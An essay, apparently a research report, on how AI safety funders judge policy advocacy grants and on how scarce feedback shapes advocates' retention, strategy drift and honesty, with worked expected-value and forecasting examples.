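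Green-Lowe had spent five years running such a system for homelessness services in about 30 counties in the western United States. A rehousing programme could earn up to eight points for providing the apartments it had promised, three for enrolling clients in health insurance and two for helping them raise their incomes. Independent judges scored anything that could not be counted, and the organisers averaged their scores and published the results. For AI policy, Green-Lowe suggested counting meetings with politicians, events, favourable press mentions, endorsements that congressional offices quote and edits to bills. A funder could overrule the total, but would have to explain why in writing.

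One grantmaker objected that groups would schedule hundreds of useless meetings in response. Green-Lowe replied that the funder could also score the quality of meetings, and keep adding factors until the total reasonably approximated what it wanted. Similarly, food inspections make food safer even though restaurants know what inspectors will check.

These comparisons are weaker than they look, because a homeless person needs an apartment and dirty kitchens are known to cause illness, but nobody has shown that meetings with congressional staff reduce the risk from AI. Adding more factors won't help if none of them has a known connection to the goal. The choice of weights can also decide the result. Suppose group A scores 9 out of 10 for activity and 3 for influence, while group B scores 3 and 8. If activity counts for 60% of the total and influence for 40%, A wins by 6.6 to 5.0. If activity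 counts for 30% and influence for 70%, B wins by 6.5 to 4.8. CAIP also had a lot to report on the measures that Green-Lowe suggested.

But this is an objection to scoring activity, and a funder can write down criteria that don't measure activity. For example, four people could each rate a group's understanding of its opponents from 1 to 10 and explain the rating before discussing it. If each rating has a typical error of two points and the errors are independent, the average has a typical error of one point. Averaging won't remove a bias that all four share, such as a former researcher's tendency to undervalue lobbyists, so the raters should have different backgrounds. Green-Lowe also wanted funders to hire people from politics and from older foundations. A rubric like this is compatible with Teles and Schmitt's approach, because the ratings still depend on trained judgment.

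Green-Lowe sent a draft of the criticism to the five largest institutional funders of AI safety a week before publishing it. Several sent corrections, but Green-Lowe says none changed the main point, that the funders applied no formal criteria to most AI governance applications. The manager at the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that any functional fund had formal criteria, and Green-Lowe replied with examples from older foundations.

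### What an expected-value estimate can decide

One donor told Green-Lowe that it tried to estimate how much good a group's laws would do if they passed, and how close they had come to passing. Green-Lowe thought this should have favoured CAIP, because its bills were less likely to pass than other groups' but would do much more good if passed. Both were reasoning about expected value, the size of a benefit multiplied by its probability.

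Suppose a campaign raises a law's chance of passing by 2 percentage points, and the law would cut the risk of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The campaign would reduce the risk by 0.02 × 0.001, or 1 in 50,000. Both inputs are guesses, and each could easily be ten times too high or too low. The last column assumes that the campaign costs $1.6 million, CAIP's budget for a year.

| | Rise in the law's chance of passing | Cut in risk if it passes | Campaign's effect on risk | Cost of cutting the risk by one in a million |
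|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both ten times lower | 0.2 points | 0.01 points | 1 in 5 million | $8 million |
| Central estimate | 2 points | 0.1 points | 1 in 50,000 | $80,000 |
| Both ten times higher | 20 points | 1 point | 1 in 500 | $800 |

The highest estimate of the effect is 10,000 times the lowest, but a funder can still use the calculation to show that a campaign is worth considering even if it will probably fail. If the funder values preventing the catastrophe at $10 trillion, the campaign is worth $200 million on the central estimate and $2 million on the lowest, and even the lowest value is more than the campaign costs. However, most serious AI safety proposals would pass the same test, and no funder can pay for all of them.

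An estimate is more useful for comparing similar grants. If two groups are campaigning for the same law, the funder doesn't need to know how much the law would affect the risk, because the effect is the same for both. The funder only needs to judge which group would do more per dollar to help the law pass. That is an ordinary political question that people who know Congress can help answer.

Choosing between a campaign and a research project is much harder, because the two estimates depend on different guesses. If the campaign looks ten times better, the difference could easily be due to error. Uncertainty can also make a grant look better than it should. Suppose the funder is 90% sure that each central guess is within a factor of ten of the true value, and thinks the guess is as likely to be too high as too low by any given multiple (a lognormal distribution). The average of the possible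 results is then roughly 1 in 7,000, about seven times the central estimate, because a few very optimistic possibilities raise it. A funder that ranks grants by this average will tend to favour the ones it understands least.

Another manager at the Long-Term Future Fund suggested comparing projects in "micro-dooms", meaning one-in-a-million reductions in the chance of catastrophe, but later decided that such estimates were too hard to get right. Green-Lowe replied that if grantmakers can't estimate even the order of magnitude, they don't know enough to pick individual grants and might as well fund every plausible project in the most effective category, which Green-Lowe believed was advocacy. That doesn't follow, because identifying the most effective category requires the same kind of estimate.

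### Counting the possible harm

The campaign in the example could only help, but real campaigns can also do harm. The table adds three possible harms, with invented figures, to the central estimate. A risk reduction of 1 in 50,000 equals 20 in a million.

| | Assumption | Change in benefit, per million |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | The campaign helps and does no harm | +20 |
| Polarisation | A 1% chance that the campaign turns AI safety into a party issue, which adds 0.1 points to the risk | −10 |
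| Bad rules | A 30% chance that the law would raise the risk by 0.1 points instead of cutting it | −12 |
| Crowding out | A better group's bill, which would also cut the risk by 0.1 points, becomes 1 point less likely to pass | −10 |
| Total | | −12 |

None of these assumptions is extreme, but together they imply that a seemingly useful campaign does more harm than good. So even a funder who is confident about the size of a benefit should check whether the overall effect is positive.

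The law might also delay or prevent some of AI's benefits. If it held back useful products worth $10 billion, raising its chance of passing by 2 percentage points would have an expected cost to society of $200 million, which is 125 times the campaign's budget. That would cancel the central estimate of the benefit when the catastrophe is valued at $10 trillion.

To limit polarisation, CAIP worked with both parties, and in April 2025 it revised its model bill to appeal more to Republicans by relying less on government officials and more on private auditors. The former employee argued that AI was becoming a political issue anyway, so the fair comparison is with the politics that would have developed without CAIP. Funders can contribute to polarisation too. Good Ventures, the main source of Open Philanthropy's money, did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI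 policy advocacy. Critics said this discouraged new groups from working with the right. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants, replied on an online forum (as lukeprog) that other donors had money for such work but good opportunities were scarce. The critics suspected that he was not meeting many of the people who could do the work.

There is less evidence about crowding out. Some funders worry that one group's meeting with a congressional office takes time that a better group could have had. The former employee thought meetings were more likely to create interest, and gave the example of Representative Bill Foster, who came to a CAIP event and later attended others on AI safety. This is only one case, and Foster may already have been interested. A funder could learn more by asking other advocates whether offices that had met CAIP were easier or harder to talk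 to afterwards.

A funder can reduce the risk of bad rules by asking to see the bill and showing it to people who oppose it. The former employee suggested that critics could ask for a sunset clause, under which a law expires unless Congress renews it. This limits the damage from a bad law, but it also gives opponents of a good law another chance to end it.

### Rules for making, renewing and ending grants

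Grantmakers can get some of the feedback they lack by recording predictions, which takes little effort. Before funding a group like CAIP, a grantmaker might write down a 60% chance that two congressional offices will accept its edits within a year, and a 20% chance that any of those edits will become law. The Brier score can then show how accurate the predictions were. Longview says on its website that its recommendations to donors include quantitative predictions. Funders should make predictions about rejected applicants too, because some will find money elsewhere, and a grantmaker who never checks on them can't discover that a refusal was a mistake.

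Independent referees are more useful when the funder knows little about politics. The funder should question them separately and ask what each has seen firsthand, so that it doesn't collect the same gossip from several people. It should also promise confidentiality, since Teles and Schmitt warn that people in a policy network may not be frank with an outside consultant. Referees can judge a group's reputation and skill, but they have no special knowledge of how much the law it supports would reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

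A portfolio review tests the funder better than it tests any one grantee. Every few years, outsiders could examine a random sample of grants and refusals and compare the funder's written reasons for each decision with what happened. They could also check whether many of the grants could fail for the same reason, as they might if ten groups all depended on Congress passing a law.

Conditions for renewal can protect grantees as well as funders. Green-Lowe wrote that if donors had made their expectations clear in 2023, CAIP might have turned down the money or refocused its work. If a group is preparing for a crisis, the conditions should test whether it is ready. A funder could describe a fictional AI disaster on a Monday and ask for a draft bill, a list of likely sponsors and answers to the main objections by Wednesday. It could then ask staff in ten important congressional offices whom they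 would call for advice. If the draft was poor and few of the staff named the group, the funder would have a good reason not to renew the grant.

The funder should also decide in advance how it would end its support. A final grant covering six months of CAIP's costs, at $133,000 a month, would have come to about $800,000. That is a lot to spend on an organisation the funder no longer believes in, but it gives staff time to find other support or hand over their contacts and draft bills. Exit conditions should depend on things the group can influence, because a deadline for the final goal, like the one that preceded MacArthur's exit from nuclear policy, can end good work when political conditions are unfavourable.

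Too many conditions would bring back the auditing that Teles feared and punish groups for adapting. Two or three are probably enough. If the political situation changes, the group should be able to propose a new condition, as long as it does so before anyone knows whether it would have met the original one.

### What AI funders disclose

Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, according to Alexander Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Its funding for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Berger wrote that on AI it funds a range of approaches and has no single theory of change. It has tried to allocate money so that an extra dollar does about the same amount of good in every area, which means funding whatever clears a cost-effectiveness bar. Berger did not explain how staff decide whether an AI policy grant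 clears that bar. lukeprog adds that even staff who work on AI often disagree about this and have never settled it by majority vote.

Berger also wants the organisation to move faster, with shorter investigations for lower-risk grants and AI tools that help staff with write-ups and cost-effectiveness calculations. Saving time on paperwork makes sense, but a small grant isn't necessarily low-risk. A $200,000 campaign could polarise an issue or help pass a bad law.

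Coefficient Giving supports its approach with examples of early bets that grew. In 2019 it made a $250,000 grant to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. MATS now takes around 100 people at a time, and says that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. This is an achievement in building a field, but it measures careers rather than changes in risk. The letter's examples of early bets are also all successes.

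Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that 30 to 60 people in the world work in AI safety grantmaking, and expected them to be directing more than $1 billion a year soon. With 60 people, that would be about $17 million each. They assess applications, design programmes and recruit founders for new organisations. Kim (2026), in *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, sees problems with both passive grantmaking (evaluating the proposals that arrive) and active grantmaking. In active grantmaking, someone who thought of a project and recruited its founder will find it hard to judge the results impartially, so outside referees are especially valuable for those grants.

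The Long-Term Future Fund was more open than most funders about its scoring. Its managers rated each application from −5 to +5 and funded those whose average exceeded a threshold, which was 2.9 at one point. But the scores had no written definitions, so applicants couldn't know what separated a 2 from a 3. The fund has since closed, and its managers decided not to pass its name to a new team, partly because they thought its track record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people.

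Some of its managers now take part in Lightcone Commons, a funding platform that makes this reliance on individuals explicit. Evaluators rank the projects, and donors choose which evaluators to follow and how much weight to give each. Teles and Schmitt would probably approve, since they thought the evaluator mattered more than the method. To tell which evaluators have good judgment, donors would still need a record of what each one predicted and what happened.

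## How does scarce feedback affect staff and strategy?

People who work to prevent rare disasters, like the grantmakers who fund them, seldom find out whether their work did any good. Over time they may grow overconfident, become discouraged and quit, or shift towards work with results they can see.

### Which policy skills improve with experience

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career on the errors of intuitive judgment, while fellow psychologist Gary Klein had studied people such as fire commanders whose intuition works well. In their joint paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The situation must contain reliable cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with fast and clear feedback, to learn those cues. Nurses in neonatal intensive care work under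 both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, partly from cues that had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus among researchers that decision-making expertise depends on conditions like these.

An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold. As an army psychologist in Israel, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he knew how well each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, but he felt as strongly as before that he understood each candidate.

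Kahneman and Klein did not discuss lobbying, but their conditions are easy to apply to it.

| Task | Reliable cues | Feedback | Can experience teach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a vote | Party, past votes, public promises | Clear, within days or weeks | Yes |
| Writing an amendment that a legislator will accept | The legislator's interests and earlier bills | Within weeks, though the legislator may hide the real reason for a refusal | Mostly |
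| Predicting how companies will respond to a law | Some, from similar laws | After years, and mixed with other causes | Slowly |
| Judging whether a law lowers the long-run risk of catastrophe | Nobody knows which cues are reliable | Perhaps never | No |

Even for votes, a high rate of correct predictions may show little skill. If 90 of 100 votes follow party lines, anyone who knows the parties' positions can predict those 90. A lobbyist can learn more by keeping a separate score for the votes that looked close beforehand.

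Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for skill that covers some parts of a job and not others. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A lobbyist finds out how a senator voted, but never how the senator would have voted without the lobbyist's visit. Years of practice can therefore make lobbyists good at predicting votes but no better at estimating their own influence, and their success at predicting votes may make them too confident in those estimates.

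Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. The doctor checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease. An advocacy group could make a milder version of this mistake by deciding that a senator can't be persuaded, never visiting, and then treating the senator's "no" vote as proof.

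The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' long-term political forecasts over many years and found them no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein concluded that such forecasting is impossible. Judging how a law will affect the risk from AI decades from now is probably no easier, although some smaller questions within it, such as whether a company's monitors catch a planted escape attempt, can be answered quickly. An organisation therefore has little reason to defer to a veteran's instincts about long-run risk, even though it has good reason to trust their instincts about next month's vote.

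### Does feedback keep people in their jobs?

In the 1970s the psychologists Richard Hackman and Greg Oldham proposed that five features make a job motivating: a variety of skills, a whole piece of work to finish, importance to other people, autonomy and feedback. The first three make the work feel meaningful, autonomy makes people feel responsible for it, and feedback tells them how it turned out. Hackman and Oldham combined scores from 1 to 7 in a formula:

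motivating potential = (variety + wholeness + importance) / 3 × autonomy × feedback

A policy analyst's job might score 6, 5 and 7 on the first three features, which average 6, and 6 on autonomy, but only 2 on feedback. The result is 6 × 6 × 2, or 72. If feedback scored 6, it would be 216. Because the formula multiplies the scores, very poor feedback greatly lowers the result even for a job that is excellent in every other way. Later research found that adding the scores predicts people's reactions at least as well as multiplying them, so poor feedback probably does less damage than the formula predicts.

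*Integrating motivational, social, and contextual work design features* (Humphrey, Nahrgang and Morgeson, 2007) pooled 259 studies of nearly 220,000 workers. Motivating features of the work itself, including the feedback it provides, accounted for 34% of the differences between workers in job satisfaction, but only 2% of the differences in their intentions to leave. Social features, such as support and feedback from other people, accounted for a further 24% of the differences in intentions to leave. Florida State University's press release about the research, *Working hard or hardly working?*, adds that workers who often received feedback from others were less inclined to quit.

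Mental health staff in Australia showed a similar split. In *Relationships between burnout, turnover intention, job satisfaction, job demands and job resources*, feedback was the best predictor of satisfaction, accounting for 11% of the differences, but rewards and recognition best predicted the intention to leave, accounting for 14%. Satisfaction seems to matter a great deal to whether volunteers stay. *Predictors of turnover amongst volunteers*, a meta-analysis of 117 studies, found a correlation of −0.58 between satisfaction and turnover.

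A job with little feedback is probably less satisfying, but the direct link between scarce feedback and leaving seems weak, and good colleagues may make up for much of the lack. All of this evidence is correlational. Someone who has already decided to leave may judge the job's feedback more harshly, and many people who intend to quit never do. ScienceForWork's *Job Characteristics Contributing to Employee Turnover* summarises a 2017 meta-analysis that linked all five of Hackman and Oldham's job features to lower turnover, but that part of the analysis used only 16 studies.

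### The callers who met a student

Experiments can show whether feedback causes a change. The best known took place at a university call centre, where paid callers asked former students for donations that partly funded scholarships but normally never met the students who benefited. In *Impact and the art of motivation maintenance* (Grant, Campbell and colleagues, 2007), 17 callers spent five minutes reading a letter from a scholarship student and about five minutes talking with him. Another 12 read the letter and discussed it among themselves, and ten carried on as usual. The call centre recorded each caller's results for a week before the meeting and for another week a month after it.

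| Group | Minutes on the phone, before | Minutes, after | Money raised, before | Money raised, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met the student | 108 | 261 | $186 | $503 |
| Read the letter only | 143 | 147 | $252 | $254 |
| Neither | 120 | 179 | $232 | $261 |

The effect is startlingly large for a ten-minute session, but there are reasons for caution. Only 39 people took part, and the researchers chose callers for the meeting by who was on shift when the student could come, rather than assigning them individually. Time on the phone also rose in the group that did nothing, and the difference between its increase and that of the callers who met the student narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). The difference in money raised was significant.

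In one of two laboratory experiments that Grant and colleagues ran next, 30 students edited job application letters for someone they believed to be a fellow student. Those who had chatted with him beforehand worked for 31 minutes on average, compared with 24 for the rest. They seemed to work longer because they felt they were helping him. A later review by Grant, Fried and Juillerat (2012) describes another call centre experiment, in which new callers got twice as many pledges in their first week as a control group.

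None of these experiments measured whether people stayed in their jobs. They are also hard to copy in preventive work, because nobody can introduce a policy analyst to a person who would have died in a catastrophe. The nearest substitute might be a legislative aide who used the analyst's memo, or an engineer who was protected by a whistleblower law when reporting a danger.

The student told callers about the organisation's work rather than their individual contributions, because nobody knew whose calls had paid for his scholarship. People may therefore not need proof of their own contribution to work harder. But the callers would presumably have worked just as hard after meeting a charming student whose scholarship had done him no good, so contact with grateful people can motivate staff without showing them whether their strategy works.

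### What activists say about burnout

Interviews with activists suggest that feeling ineffective is one of many causes of burnout. In *Study Shows Racism and Sexism Contribute to Animal Activist “Burnout”*, Simpson (2019) describes a study in which researchers interviewed 17 American animal rights activists. Gorski and Lopresti-Goodman, who worked on the study, list three groups of causes: the activists' own psychology, the culture of their organisations and movement, and infighting and marginalisation. The researchers defined burnout as stress that forces committed people to disengage, so the study can't show how often exhausted activists carry on.

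*Activist Burnout Among Climate Justice Activists in Austria*, an interview study, comes closer to the experience of people who fear a catastrophe. The activists felt powerless against an existential crisis, but also felt that they had no alternative to working on it. There were never enough others willing to take responsibility, so they gave up friends, family and hobbies. Better feedback might not have helped them, because it could have confirmed that their work was making little difference.

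The causes of burnout also overlap. In *Burnout among disability activists in England*, 119 respondents felt at least somewhat burnt out, and 76 people chose more than one cause from a list that included activism, home life and other work.

Most studies of why activists stay or leave include only people who are still active, or only people who have burnt out. For *Why do climate activists stay and why do they leave?*, Castiglione, Waltzer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 young volunteers from California climate groups, including both people who had stayed and people who had left. They concluded that people stayed partly because they believed activists could make a difference and because they celebrated their wins.

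| Mentioned in the interview | 18 who stayed | 17 who left |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that people can make a difference together | 56% | 59% |
| Belief that their own organisation can make a difference | 33% | 41% |
| Celebrating wins | 22% | 29% |
| Hope of reaching the group's goals | 44% | 18% |
| Training or mentoring from other members | 56% | 12% |
| Burnout or overwork | 78% | 53% |

These simple counts give only mixed support to that conclusion. People who left were slightly more likely than those who stayed to mention celebrating wins and their belief in collective action, possibly because the interviewer asked them what had kept them involved while they were members. The two groups differed much more in how often they mentioned hope and mentoring.

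Surprisingly, more people who stayed than people who left mentioned burnout. With so few people, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 16% of the time. If the gap is real, the most likely reason is that people who stay do more of the work. Either way, an organisation can't assume that its exhausted members are the ones about to leave.

### Pay, leadership and better offers

*The State Of Animal Advocacy In The U.S. & Canada*, a Faunalytics survey of 161 animal advocates, 108 of them paid, found that they stayed with each organisation for a median of 2.3 years. The most common reasons for leaving were problems with leadership (40%), a better opportunity (35%), no longer wanting to do that kind of advocacy (27%) and burnout (21%).

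Faunalytics also ranked seven predictors of whether paid advocates intended to stay in the movement. Reasonable demands came first, followed by fit with the organisation, support and opportunities, and leadership. The feeling of making a difference came fifth, ahead of pay and burnout. The sample was not representative and the ranking does not establish causes, but it gives managers no reason to blame scarce feedback when staff want to leave before they have looked at workloads and leadership.

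Pay seems to have less effect on whether staff leave than many people expect. ScienceForWork's *Employee Turnover*, which draws on a review of 316 studies, describes the effect as small to moderate. This average may not apply to AI policy, where an AI company could offer a nonprofit's analyst several times their current salary. Insecure funding can also force staff out, however they feel about the feedback. The Center for AI Policy's staff lost their jobs when it ran out of money.

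Fast staff turnover makes the lack of feedback worse. Four years is a reasonable time to wait before treating the defeat of a bill in Congress as settled. If people leave at a steady rate and half have gone after 2.3 years, only about 30% remain after four, so most of the people who fought the bill would have left the organisation before it was clear whether the defeat had lasted.

### Why people leave AI policy jobs

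The public evidence on AI policy and safety staff is mainly individual accounts. The clearest one about feedback comes from Ajeya Cotra, who left Coefficient Giving after more than nine years. In *I'm never satisfied*, she writes that none of her projects lasted two years. She repeatedly committed to an ambitious project, lost faith in its theory of change within 6 to 18 months, and then spent another two to four months searching for something with more impact.

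Scarce feedback probably contributed to this cycle, because nobody could tell Cotra whether a project was worth continuing. It can't be the whole explanation, since colleagues worked under the same conditions and, in Cotra's view, had found ways to be useful. The cycle also continued after Cotra moved to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Writing with a co-author who was always available when doubts arose did help there. This fits the finding by Humphrey and colleagues that social features of a job are strongly related to whether people want to leave.

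Other people who left had different reasons:

- Dean Ball, who had worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *Know Thyself* that the main task was complete and that he could do more for AI policy from outside government.
- Miles Brundage left OpenAI in 2024 for more independence and more freedom to publish, according to Brundage, in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*.
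- A research director at the UK AI Security Institute left a "favourite job to date" for family reasons, as *Reflections on AISI* explains.

Four accounts can't show how common any reason is, and people who publish their reasons are likely to be senior and to have good options. Farewell messages also leave things out. Cotra first thought of writing to colleagues about years of failing to add value, but Cotra's manager suggested reassuring the team, and the message sincerely did so. Anyone who studied only that message would have missed the main reason for leaving. An anonymous survey some months after people leave would be better evidence, especially if it included people who stayed.

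### How a strategy drifts

Strategy drift is a gradual change in what an organisation pursues, without anyone deciding that the new aim serves its mission better. In 1940, the sociologist Robert Merton described one way this happens, which he called the displacement of goals. People follow a rule because it serves a purpose, and eventually treat following the rule as the purpose. For example, an advocacy group might start meeting legislators to win a law on audits, then come to judge itself by its meetings rather than by progress towards the law.

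An organisation can also drift towards work that produces visible wins. Suppose a group spends half its staff time working on bills, which brings a success most years, and half preparing for a crisis, which shows no results unless the crisis comes. If managers move five percentage points of staff time each year towards whatever produced results, preparation will fall from 50% to 10% in eight years. Each year's change would look sensible, so the group could largely abandon preparation without ever deciding to.

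Funders can encourage this. Liz Ruedy warned in her Democracy Fund essay that choosing only "safer" work, with clear evidence by a set date, may create false certainty that it is the right work. Groups also adapt to the money available. If research grants are easier to get than money for lobbying, a group may replace a lobbyist with a researcher to survive. That could be a good choice, but the group should ask whether it would make the same change if the money came without conditions.

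The Townsend movement is a classic case. In 1933 Francis Townsend, a Californian doctor, proposed a pension of $200 a month for retired Americans over 60. Clubs across the country campaigned for it, and by 1936 they had more than two million members. Then the new Social Security system and an improving economy made the plan much less appealing, and by 1951 fewer than 60,000 members remained. In a 1955 study of the decline, the sociologist Sheldon Messinger described an organisation that had turned to selling products such as vitamins and whose clubs increasingly met for card games and other entertainment.

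Messinger concluded that keeping the organisation going had become more important than winning the pension. The growth of activities with no political content supports this but doesn't prove it. Vitamin sales could have paid for lobbying, card games could have kept members together until Congress was more receptive, and the leaders continued to promote the pension. The best test would be records showing how much of the money and time still went to lobbying.

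MacArthur's shift in 2017 towards protecting existing nuclear treaties was an adaptation rather than drift, because the foundation had a reason for the change and decided to make it. Its weakness was that the foundation hardly changed its methods or expected outcomes.

### Strategic patience or sunk cost?

Ruedy asked how a funder can distinguish the "strategic patience" that long-term work requires from the "sunk cost bias" that makes people continue a losing strategy. The two look the same from outside, because in both cases people continue without results.

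People tend to persist with their own failures. In a 1976 experiment, the psychologist Barry Staw had business students divide $20 million between two parts of an imaginary company. Students who had earlier chosen to invest in one part, then learnt that it had done badly, gave it about $13 million. Those who learnt that somebody else had made the same choice gave it about $9 million. The money was imaginary, but the result suggests that the person who chose a strategy should not be the one who decides whether to continue it.

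Patience with a strategy is reasonable if its chance of success in the coming years still makes it better than the alternatives. Suppose a group thinks its strategy has a 50% chance of being sound. A sound strategy has a 10% chance of succeeding each year, and an unsound one never succeeds. The chance of success in the first year is therefore 5%.

| Years without success | Probability that the strategy is sound | Chance of success next year |
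|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 37% | 3.7% |
| 9 | 28% | 2.8% |

If another strategy at the same cost offers a steady 3% chance a year of the same benefit, the group should switch after nine years without success. The amount it has already spent doesn't affect this decision. Someone who gave up after 18 months would have left far too early, a mistake that people who doubt themselves are more likely to make.

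Early signs can shorten the nine-year wait for evidence. Suppose a sound strategy would attract a sponsor for the bill within two years with 70% probability, and an unsound one with 20%. If no sponsor appears, the likelihood ratio is 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, and the probability that the strategy is sound falls from 50% to 27%. Two years without a sponsor is therefore slightly stronger evidence against the strategy than nine years without a success. So patience can be judged by whether people can name the early signs they expect, and whether they named them before the signs failed to appear.

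### Forecasts with scores

Short-range forecasts give staff some of the fast feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider essential. Each forecast needs a probability, a date and a result that nobody can argue about, such as whether a committee will vote on a bill by June. In a forecasting tournament that American intelligence agencies funded from 2011 to 2015, researchers gave randomly chosen participants only about an hour of training in probability. The training modestly improved their accuracy, by roughly 6% to 11%.

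An organisation needs many forecasts to learn anything from them. Suppose someone gives a 70% probability to each of a series of events, but only half of them happen. The organisation would need about 47 forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting this overconfidence at the usual 5% significance level. At 15 minutes each, that is about 12 hours of work, spread over a year. The larger problem may be that staff choose questions that are easy to score, and then give too much attention to the topics those questions cover. The organisation would also learn nothing from a good record about the person's judgment of long-run risk.

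Judgment can improve even without feedback if people become more consistent. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study of 29 clinicians who diagnosed patients from personality tests. The researcher built a statistical model of how each clinician weighed the test scores, then compared the clinician with the model on new patients. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because the models weighed the scores the same way every time.

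A policy group could do something similar by writing down how much weight it gives to a bill's sponsor, committee and opponents, then applying those weights to every campaign. This would help only where the group's judgment was already somewhat accurate. If nobody knows how to judge a risk, consistency would remove visible disagreements without making the judgments more accurate.

### Reviews, outside critics and tripwires

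A decision review asks whether a choice was sensible given what people knew at the time. Without one, staff will tend to draw too strong a conclusion from the result. Suppose a good campaign strategy wins 40% of the time and a poor one 25%. If staff start out 50% confident that their strategy is the good one, one win should raise their confidence to only 62%, and one loss should lower it to 44%. One in 16 groups with the poor strategy will win twice in a row by luck. Kahneman and Klein warn that lucky people are prone to an illusion of skill.

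The simplest way to keep the result from influencing a review is to hold the review before the result is known. A group could record its reasons and main alternatives a week before a vote, and ask a colleague from another team to criticise them. This takes a few hours of staff time at the busiest moment of a campaign, so it makes sense only for important decisions.

Klein's "premortem" is even quicker. Members of a team imagine that their plan has been a disaster and take two minutes to write down why. Each then reads out reasons, starting with the leader. This helps people voice doubts they would otherwise suppress as the organisation commits to the plan. The evidence for it is that people think of more criticisms when they treat an outcome as certain. This doesn't establish that their plans turn out better, but the exercise takes so little time that it is worth doing even if it only helps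 occasionally.

Staw's experiment suggests that outside critics are useful because they did not choose the strategy. New staff have the same advantage. Staw and other researchers followed 132 California banks for nine years and found that those with more turnover among senior executives were more willing to write off bad loans. Newcomers may have exaggerated the losses to blame their predecessors, but a little turnover can evidently help an organisation admit a mistake. Using critics takes money and staff time, and a campaign may have to show them plans it wants to keep from opponents. Critics are also less independent than they look if they come from the same small circle of funders and friends.

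A dated tripwire commits an organisation to reconsider its strategy if something has not happened by a certain day. The group whose bill needed a sponsor, for example, would reconsider after two years without one. A tripwire will sometimes stop good work, because even a sound strategy in that example had a 30% chance of finding no sponsor in time. Missing the date should therefore lead to a review by somebody who did not design the strategy. To continue, the group should have to give a reason it did not have at the start, such as a new committee chair who supports the bill. Otherwise it can move the date every two years and never reconsider.

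### Telling staff the truth

An honest account of the work might read: "Our memo led one senator to add a reporting clause. The bill would probably have passed without us, and we don't know whether the clause makes a disaster less likely." Many managers would rather announce a victory, and they may fear that staff will leave if they hear how little anyone knows about the work's effect.

Nobody seems to have tested whether accounts like this affect retention in preventive policy work. The closest evidence gives some reason to think staff could tolerate them. Advocates' plans to stay depended more on workload and leadership than on feeling effective, and the callers worked harder after hearing about a shared achievement. But the callers did not respond to the letter alone, so a written account may do little for morale unless staff also meet the people who used their work.

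The strongest reason for honesty is its effect on strategy. If managers tell staff that every law passed has prevented a disaster, staff will sensibly ask for more of the same laws, and nobody will have a reason to check whether those laws work. Honesty is also risky, because a funder or an opponent may quote a leaked admission of doubt. A group can reduce that risk by giving its funders the same account it gives its staff, so that the funders already know about its doubts.
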